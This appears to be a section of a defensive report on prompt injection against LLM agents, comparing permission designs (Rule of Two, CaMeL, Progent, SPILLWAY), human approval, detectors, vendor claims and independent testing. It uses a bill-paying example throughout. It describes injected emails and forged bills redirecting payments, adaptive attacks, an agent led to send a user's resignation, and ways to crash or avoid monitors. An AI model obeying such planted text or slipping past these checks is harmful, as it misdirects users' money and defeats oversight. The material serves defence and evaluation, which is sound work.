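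A sandbox doesn't prevent misuse of tools the agent is supposed to have. A bill-paying agent needs access to the bank from inside the sandbox, so a payment triggered by an injected prompt can go out the same way as a legitimate one.

Sophos recommends keeping passwords and access keys away from the agent. The agent calls a tool by name, and a separate process adds the credential and returns only the result. If the agent can still choose the web address, an injection may make it send the request and the credential to an attacker's server. A safer tool fixes the address and accepts only a few parameters. A bill-paying tool, for example, could accept a supplier's name and an amount, then look up the account number itself. The agent could then not leak the bank password or pay the false account in version B.

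### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple way to decide which powers to remove. Until detectors can reliably recognise injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or the company should have another reliable way to validate its actions. A session here means one continuous context, so the agent can't carry over planted text from an earlier session.

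The bill-paying agent has all three, because it reads strangers' email, can see the bank account and sends money. The company could let it read email only from trusted senders, though an attacker who took over a supplier's mailbox would still get through. It could remove access to the real bank account, but the agent would then be suitable only for testing. More usefully, it could let the agent prepare payments but send each one only if the receiving account is approved or a person confirms the payment.

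An agent's powers can also change partway through a session. Meta describes an agent that starts by browsing the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It may have read an injection by then, but it can't send private data out.

The rule is meant to prevent the most serious outcomes. An agent without access to private data could still spread spam or give its user false information, and Meta says following the rule isn't enough to prevent such harms. Meta also acknowledges that the rule suits some popular uses badly, such as background processes, where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

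### What human approval can catch

Human approval works best when the dangerous part of an action is easy to see. In version A, the confirmation screen shows a payment to a stranger, and an attentive user should refuse it. In version B, it shows the expected supplier and amount with an account number that few people know by heart. The user will probably approve the payment unless the screen also shows that the account number has changed.

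If a human reviewer misses 10% of harmful requests and judges each one independently, an agent that makes 20 harmful requests has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. In practice the miss rate may rise as requests pile up, because people get tired of approving things and are likely to look less carefully after dozens of harmless actions.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who initially catches 90% of harmful calls and gets worse with fatigue and repeated requests. When approval was the only defence, an attacker in full control of the model achieved a severe action in every run. Without fatigue, the rate was still 92.6%. Automatically refusing everything after the first request cut the rate to 17.3%, and allowing two requests cut it to 37.4%. With task permissions as well, no severe action got through.

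These figures depend on assumptions about the reviewer, not on measurements of people. They still support a design in which software blocks actions that clearly break a rule and sends a limited number of unclear cases to a person. In the simulation, attacks got past the task permissions in 23.1% of runs. Reviewing most actions that followed untrusted input lowered the remaining attacks to 8.7% of runs, but it also produced more than one approval request for every two ordinary tasks.

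### CaMeL and the bill

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from planning. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe it as one of several systems that enforce security outside the model. On version A of the bill payment, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to pay a bill in the inbox. A language model writes a short program from this request alone. The program finds the bill, takes the payee, account number and amount from it, and makes one payment.
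2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program. The inbox search returns the real bill and the planted email that orders a transfer to somebody else.
3. The order can't add a second payment, because the planner wrote the program without reading the emails.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to each value that record where it came from and who may receive it. The account number carries a label showing that it came from an email.
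5. Before the payment tool runs, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. It makes the payment only if the policy allows an account number from that source.

The labels matter even in version A. If a language model extracts the details from the search results, the planted email might cause it to return the attacker's account number. The program would still make only one payment, but the money would go to the attacker unless the policy blocked it.

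No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded on AgentDojo. With the defence, the agent completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

In version B, the planner writes the same program and nothing tries to change it, so the outcome depends entirely on the policy. If the policy accepts account numbers from emails, CaMeL pays the forger. If it rejects them, CaMeL also blocks payment of real bills whose account numbers appear only in an email. The policy could ask the user to approve such payments, but that brings back the problems of human approval. It could instead require the number to come from the company's supplier records, a rule CaMeL would reliably enforce.

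Some tasks don't allow a clean separation between planning and untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to read an email and add it to the calendar if it is a meeting request, so the email has to affect what the agent does next. CaMeL also doesn't try to stop an injection that only makes the agent write a misleading summary. Its developers showed that information can leak indirectly too, for example through whether an attacker can make the program stop with an error.

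### An adaptive test of enforcement outside the model

CaMeL's result comes from tests with static attacks, as did the early results for the detectors that adaptive attackers later defeated. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent, which restricts tool calls, would also fail against adaptive attacks. They work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools of this kind, and their study hasn't been peer reviewed.

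Progent's checks are fixed software, but a language model writes the rules and can widen them as the agent learns more about the task. The adaptive attack targeted that model by presenting the harmful action as a necessary, already approved step. The agent and the rule-writing model both ran on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows averages over three runs.

| | No defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
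|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held up, but the test was weak. The attack used one handwritten template and no automated search. Its milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, which would explain why this attack did worse than the static one. The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent because no attack on them worked even without it.

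Narisetty and colleagues conclude that the result is consistent with the idea that enforcement outside the model is harder to defeat than detection, but doesn't prove it. They expect that a stronger attack could still succeed, especially one that is optimised using the model's weights or uses only permitted actions. Task tampering uses only permitted actions, and Progent stopped very little of it in the earlier test. With the protection in place, agents also completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

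### SPILLWAY's check on recipients

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) is designed to give similar protection without a plan or new rules for each task. It checks where an action would send something. Tools often return names, addresses and account numbers in labelled fields, such as the sender field of an email, whereas an attacker usually writes in free text, such as the body.

This check lets the call through if the user named the recipient. If the recipient appears only in what the agent has read, it must come from a labelled field in a tool's response and must not also appear in free text. A few fixed rules cover other legitimate cases. A separate filter removes text that looks like an instruction or claims that a payee's account has changed. A language model can overturn some refusals, but never when the recipient appears in text that the filter removed.

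Lim and colleagues tested three models in AgentDojo's four settings. With no defence, the standard attack redirected an action to the attacker's target in 30.5% of cases on average. With SPILLWAY, it never did so in 2,847 attempts. Agents with SPILLWAY completed 52.2% of clean tasks, compared with 54.0% without a defence, and SPILLWAY added less than half a second per task.

One of the filter's rules matches the template of the standard attack, so the filter's results on that attack are little evidence of how it handles others. The evidence for the recipient check is more convincing, since the check stopped every redirection in tests on one model without the filter. Lim and colleagues also replayed attacks that an optimiser had developed against other defences, but nobody optimised an attack against SPILLWAY itself. SPILLWAY blocked all 389 attacks optimised against Progent, though four of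 them had served as examples during development. In a further set optimised against DRIFT, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

The check assumes that attackers can't write in the labelled fields, but anyone who sends an email controls its sender address. Lim and colleagues ran 126 attacks from the attacker's own address, and only one worked on an undefended agent. SPILLWAY blocked that attack, but one is too few to show that the check is safe in this situation.

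In a banking task that involves paying a bill, the language model approved a transfer to the attacker's account when it could overturn refusals without the filter. With the filter, SPILLWAY refused the transfer. The forged bill in version B is harder to stop because it needn't contain an instruction or mention a change of account. The recipient check would refuse an account number that appears only in the email's text, but the language model might then approve the payment as an ordinary bill. If the bank's payment history gives the supplier's real number in a labelled field, SPILLWAY can accept that number without consulting the model. SPILLWAY doesn't cover attacks that change only what the agent writes to a legitimate recipient.

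### Why few products use these designs

According to Sophos, no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the related Dual LLM pattern, which also separates trusted planning from untrusted text. Sophos's examples included Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI. The only source here for this claim is an SC Media article, which is undated but cites a study from April 2026. Companies may have adopted parts of these designs without announcing it.

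One likely reason is the effort required. Narisetty and colleagues note that a developer has to rewrite an agent to use CaMeL, whereas Progent can run between an existing agent and its tools. With SPILLWAY, someone has to specify which fields of each new tool identify a recipient.

Restrictions can also make agents less useful. Sophos reports that trial projects have failed because restrictions left agents unable to do anything valuable. Many people want an agent because it can read their data, understand messages from outside and act on them, but the Rule of Two forbids that combination without supervision.

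### What detection still contributes

Detection lowers the number of attacks that reach these limits. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that about two in five injections worked on two small models with no other defence. Two commercial-grade detectors caught effective attacks no more reliably than ineffective ones. The attacks they missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46% for those they caught, so blocking 70% of such attacks should reduce successful ones by roughly 70%.

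An alarm can also warn a company while an attack is still in progress. *AgentShield* (2026) describes a monitor that plants decoys, such as fake tools that no real task requires. It raised an alarm in only about a quarter to a third of attempted attacks, but caught 117 of the 129 that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 that succeeded on GPT-5 mini. It raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The alarm comes only after the agent has started to obey the attacker, so the company still needs to limit what the agent can do in the meantime. An attacker who learned which tools were fake could avoid them.

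Logs from detectors and monitors help investigators work out what happened. SPILLWAY keeps the passages its filter removes, so an investigator can compare them with the calls the agent proposed. Sophos recommends logging every change to an agent's long-term memory. An instruction planted there loads again in each new session, so an investigator who finds only the email that carried it may leave the instruction in place.

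## What security vendors and AI developers claim for their detectors

Some sellers of prompt injection detectors admit that attacks will get through, while others promise safety. Few publish results that a buyer could compare, so a bold claim is little evidence that a product works better than one whose seller lists many limitations.

### What AI developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they haven't solved prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) says the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. Atlas is a browser in which ChatGPT can click, type and visit pages for the user.

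OpenAI had just updated Atlas because its automated attacker had found a new class of attacks. The attacker is a language model that writes an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reviews the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

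Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses first. The post gives no attack success rate from before or after the update, so readers can't judge how much the update helped. OpenAI has since published such rates for newer models in its system cards.

Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection" and that even a 1% attack success rate is a meaningful risk. It also published a rare comparison of its models with and without their safeguards. The safeguards include classifiers that scan untrusted content, and Anthropic had improved them since the first preview of its browser extension. The last two columns are calculated from Anthropic's figures.

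| Model | Attack success, model alone | With old safeguards | With new safeguards | Successful attacks removed by old safeguards | Removed by new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | 22% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% | 22% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 8% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 5% | 83% |

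The old safeguards stopped fewer than a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They may have done better when Anthropic introduced them, because the test combined techniques that attackers may have developed later. The new safeguards helped much more, but Anthropic didn't say how often they interrupt legitimate work. The rates are per attempt, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment.

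A later help page, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, gives an attack success rate below 0.08% for the current configuration with Claude Opus 4.8. One classifier checks incoming content and another checks each action before it runs. At 0.08% per attempt, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once. The test combines techniques already known to work, and Anthropic says "the risk is not zero" and warns that new techniques could succeed.

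On the same page, Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents or process medical information, even with its classifiers in place. That advice covers paying a bill from a bank account. Anthropic also tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does in their browser. By default, though, the newer version of the extension's side panel runs actions that Claude considers low-risk without asking the user first.

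Google and Microsoft have made a similar admission through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. In an issue brief, the Forum says that developers "have ongoing work to do" against prompt injection, and it divides responsibility for agent security among developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool providers and users. The brief is a joint position and doesn't describe how well any member's product works. Google's own post on Workspace, by Gavish, uses the word "mitigating" in its title, which is a weaker claim than "preventing".

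### What security products promise

In an FAQ last modified on 23 October 2026, Norton says that its Safe AI feature "makes using AI agents safe by stopping threats before they happen". The FAQ lists prompt injection among the "confirmed threats" that Safe AI blocks automatically.

The word "confirmed" makes the promise much weaker. Norton uses it for threats that receive the verdict "deny", so the claim amounts to saying that Safe AI blocks whatever it has decided to block. The FAQ gives no detection rate, and a product that recognised only one injection in ten could truthfully make the same claim.

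Elsewhere in the FAQ, Norton hints that the setting that looks for hidden instructions in web pages and files can raise false alarms. It advises users to turn the setting off only if it interferes with content they trust.

Avast sells protection based on the same engine, Sage, and lists the same confirmed threats. In its FAQ, updated on 28 May 2026, Avast says that agents can work fast "without letting threats slip through", but it doesn't say that the product makes them safe. Norton may have added features since then, but the two brands belong to one company, so their different wording is poor evidence that their protection differs.

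PointGuard AI (2026) announced guardrails "designed to prevent" indirect prompt injection, which describes an aim rather than a measured result. CrowdStrike says its Falcon Guardian controls protect "supported AI interactions" against threats such as prompt injection, so a buyer needs to know which interactions are supported.

Journalists can also make a claim sound stronger. TechRadar described Bitdefender's free AI Guardian for Mac as a tool that "blocks prompt injection" in the headline of *The agent itself has become its own entity to secure* (Udinmwen, 4 October 2026). The wording is TechRadar's, so it shouldn't be treated as Bitdefender promising complete protection.

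The makers of open-source tools tend to be more direct. CloneGuard's *Limitations* page says that its detector makes attacks harder but doesn't eliminate them. When its developers had Claude write attacks and adapt them to the detector, 16.7% got through. The page doesn't give the number of attempts, which could be as low as six. CloneGuard's false-positive rates come from coding agents only, and the project describes its behavioural rules for browser and financial agents as experimental.

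Agent Threat Rules (ATR) says that it misses reworded attacks and needs other safeguards, but it also claims that its rules cover all ten categories in a standard list of agent risks and 78 of 85 techniques (91.8%) in another. A category can count as covered when a few rules address it, even if those rules miss most of the attacks in it. High coverage is therefore compatible with the 38.5% recall that ATR reports on the full garak corpus.

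ATR lists Microsoft, Cisco and Gen Digital among the organisations that use or have merged its rules. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for example, updates its copy every week. Such adoption shows that large companies find the rules worth including, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the rules stop in their products.

Buyers of cloud guardrails also need to check which text the detector scans. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, which summarises guidance from Amazon Web Services, says that a guardrail attached to a Bedrock agent applies to the user's input and the agent's final answer. The attack filter examines outside text that the agent reads in between, such as an injected email, only if developers tag that text as user input. Without this step, even an excellent detector could miss the attack because it never scans the email. The summary dates from October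 2025 or earlier, and Amazon may have changed the product since.

### Why Sage lets actions through when it fails

Gen Digital made Sage fail open so that an error in Sage never stops the agent. Failing closed would block the action instead.

A simple calculation shows why this matters to users. Suppose that Sage had an error on one tool call in 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. If every error blocked the call, the chance of at least one interruption in a job with 200 calls would be

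1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Many users would probably turn off a product that broke almost a fifth of their long jobs, and would then have no protection. If Sage fails open and the errors are random, a detection rate of 80% falls only to 79.92%.

However, the errors may not be random. An attacker who found an input that reliably crashed the check could get a dangerous action through every time. Gen Digital doesn't report any such attack, but the design creates the risk, and the public code increases it because attackers can study it.

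Sage can also lose part of its protection even when it has no internal error. According to Norton, Safe AI keeps applying its local rules if it can't reach the services that check web addresses and packages. A malicious address that only the reputation service recognises would then pass. The alternative, again, would be to block an agent's work whenever the connection dropped.

Gen Digital provides a harmless test command that Sage should block, so users can check that Sage is running. The test can't show whether Sage will finish checking a different command an hour later.

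A company could handle errors differently depending on the action. It could let ordinary file reads proceed but hold payments until the check works again or a person approves them, since paying a bill late usually costs less than paying a thief. Sage's existing "ask" verdict could serve this purpose, although asking after every error would bring back some of the interruptions. CloneGuard recommends Cursor's option to fail closed as one of several further protections.

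### Why companies decline to promise full protection

The companies themselves give some of the reasons detection falls short. OpenAI says the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging" and that an agent may meet hostile instructions across an "effectively unbounded surface area" of emails, documents and websites. ATR's admission about reworded attacks is a related reason.

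Companies also acknowledge that attackers adapt. OpenAI expects them to continue adapting, Anthropic warns of attacks that its tests didn't cover, and CloneGuard reports its own failures against an adaptive attacker. This reason has the best experimental support, because published defences with near-perfect results on static attacks later failed against attackers who could revise their texts.

False alarms are a third reason vendors don't promise more, though vendors seldom say so. Norton says only that its strictest setting may cause more interruptions. A setting strict enough to justify a guarantee would probably make the product unusable. This is an inference, but a strong one, because tests of text detectors showed that a threshold low enough to catch most attacks often stops a large share of legitimate tasks.

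Fear of lawsuits may also explain why these companies avoid guarantees, but this is an inference, because none of them says so. A customer who lost money after a promise of complete protection would have an obvious complaint. Anthropic's statement that users remain responsible for Claude's actions fits this explanation. Legal caution doesn't stop every company from using the word "safe", since Norton's bolder wording includes it.

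A disclaimer may reflect technical knowledge, legal caution or both, and readers can't tell which from its wording. The developers' disclaimers are credible because outside studies of detectors reached the same conclusion.

### Who gains from each argument

Companies that sell behavioural monitoring have a reason to stress the limits of text filters. One of them, Straiker, sells a monitor that examines the user's request, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results together. In a post for the company, *You Can't Filter Your Way Out of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Shrivastava (2026) quotes Rob van der Veer, founder of the OWASP AI Exchange security project, who calls scanning for malicious instructions "one of the least effective approaches".

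Shrivastava argues that filters inspect the user's prompt, the channel an indirect attacker is least likely to use. This is a fair criticism of guardrails that check only the user's input and the final answer, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's classifiers, which scan all untrusted content, or to the detectors in Liu's tests, which scored tool outputs.

Her better argument comes from van der Veer's example of a bug tracker. Its entries are full of legitimate instructions to change software, and an agent that fixes bugs is supposed to act on them. A filter strict enough to catch a planted instruction there would also flag ordinary requests. Shrivastava expects a company to loosen or switch off such a filter within a week.

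Shrivastava doesn't give a detection or false-positive rate for Straiker's own monitor. Examining more of the agent's work gives a monitor more evidence, but TraceAegis and Task Shield also examine actions, and both raised many false alarms in independent tests. She accepts that some attacks will succeed and recommends tight permissions alongside detection.

Křoustek, writing for Gen Digital, says that "runtime protection alone isn't enough" and recommends checks before installation and trust signals across marketplaces. The advice is sound, but both measures are part of Gen Digital's Agent Trust Hub, so the disclaimer also gives customers a reason to use more of the company's services.

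AI developers have a different interest, because they sell the agents. Anthropic published its browser results when it opened its extension to all Max plan subscribers, and said the improvements had informed its decision to widen access. The figures are useful, but Anthropic chose the attacks, ran the test and decided what to publish.

### Independent tests of commercial products

In March 2026, the testing company NSS Labs said on its announcements page, *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026), that nobody had yet independently validated AI guardrails through standardised testing. Researchers had already tested some commercial detectors, including Google's Model Armor, but buyers had no common test for comparing products.

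NSS Labs published a test method in April. Its eight parts include resistance to prompt injection, the security of tool calls, and speed. Vendors don't receive all the test cases in advance. NSS Labs tests each product only on features that its vendor publicly documents, so a product with narrow claims may face an easier test than one with broad claims, and their overall scores could be hard to compare.

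The page's announcements include no guardrail results, but they do include a June 2026 test of a Zscaler product that protects ordinary web traffic, which shows what buyers of older security products can expect. NSS Labs reported that the product blocked 98.65% of malware samples and wrongly blocked 15 of 4,098 legitimate samples (about 0.4%).

F5 hired the test laboratory SecureIQLab to test its AI Guardrails. SecureIQLab ran 19,679 attacks in ten categories and reported that the product was 99.3% effective against direct prompt injection. F5 says it took no part in designing or running the test. F5's page gives no result for indirect injection. It also gives no false-positive rate, which matters because a product that blocked every input would have scored 100%.

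SecureIQLab has also planned a test that no vendor commissioned. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* describes 32 scenarios covering inputs, outputs and retrieved content, and the inclusion of retrieved content makes the test more relevant to indirect injection than F5's headline figure. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an association of antivirus companies and laboratories, lists 20 July 2026 as the publication date in its *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026).

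Antivirus laboratories are only starting to test agent protection. AMTSO's 17 July newsletter (AMTSO, 2026) lists recent and upcoming tests of Android antivirus, spam filters, endpoint protection and sandboxes. The association adopted its first guidelines for testing agent security products on 2 September, according to AMTSO's *Documents*.

The June draft, AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), deals with several ways in which a test can flatter a product:

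- An attack should work when the product is off. Otherwise, stopping it proves nothing.
- If the AI model refuses an attack by itself, the product gets no credit.
- A product that raises an alarm after the data has gone has detected the attack but not prevented it.
- Testers should repeat runs where an agent's behaviour varies and report the spread of results.
- They should report false positives separately, and include legitimate work that looks risky, such as an analyst's approved export of many records.

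These rules would make results much easier to interpret, but the draft has two important gaps. It doesn't require testers to revise attacks in response to the product, and it doesn't set a false-positive rate at which to compare detection. It also counts asking the user for approval as prevention if this stops the attack. A product that asked about every action could therefore do well on prevention, and only the separate report on interruptions would show that it asked too often.

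Three of the draft's 14 contributing members work for Gen Digital, and others work for test laboratories. Their experience is useful, but both groups have a commercial interest in what counts as a good result. Knowles (2026) reports in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that F5, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft supported an NSS Labs white paper on testing guardrails. These companies also have a commercial interest, since all three sell AI security products or services.

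### What a buyer should ask for

The most useful single figure is the detection rate at a low false-positive rate that the buyer sets in advance. A vendor that quotes only "99% detection" should be able to say how many harmless inputs the product flagged at the same setting.

The test should use the buyer's own tool outputs, since results on one benchmark hardly predicted results on another. The buyer can record what its agent's tools return during normal work, remove confidential details without changing the format, and run the detector on these records. If 3,000 clean outputs produce no alarm, the true false-positive rate is probably below 0.1%, provided the outputs are varied and typical of the agent's work. The buyer should choose the detector's threshold using a different set of records.

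To find out what the product adds, the buyer can run the same attacks with and without it. If b is the attack success rate without the product and p the rate with it, the share of otherwise successful attacks that it stops is

(b − p) / b

Suppose an agent resists 90 of 100 attacks by itself and a detector stops five of the other ten. A vendor could report that 95% of attacks failed, but the detector stopped only half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

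Tests of a detector should also use attacks that adapt to it. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, criticises agent benchmarks because their test cases are fixed in advance and their attacks don't respond to the defence. A buyer should ask how many attempts the testers had, whether they could see the detector's verdict, and how the attack success rate grew with more attempts. Testing for task tampering, such as a forged bill with a false account number, would show whether the product covers more than planted instructions.

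Several questions about the product's setup need no test:

- Which text and actions does the product check, and does this include every tool output?
- What happens when it crashes, times out or loses its connection?
- How often does it ask for approval, and does the request show enough for a person to spot a wrong payee or amount?
- Who paid for the published test, and which versions of the product and the AI model did it cover?

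AMTSO warns that test results may not carry over to another model or a new release, so buyers should repeat the test after a major update to the detector or the agent.
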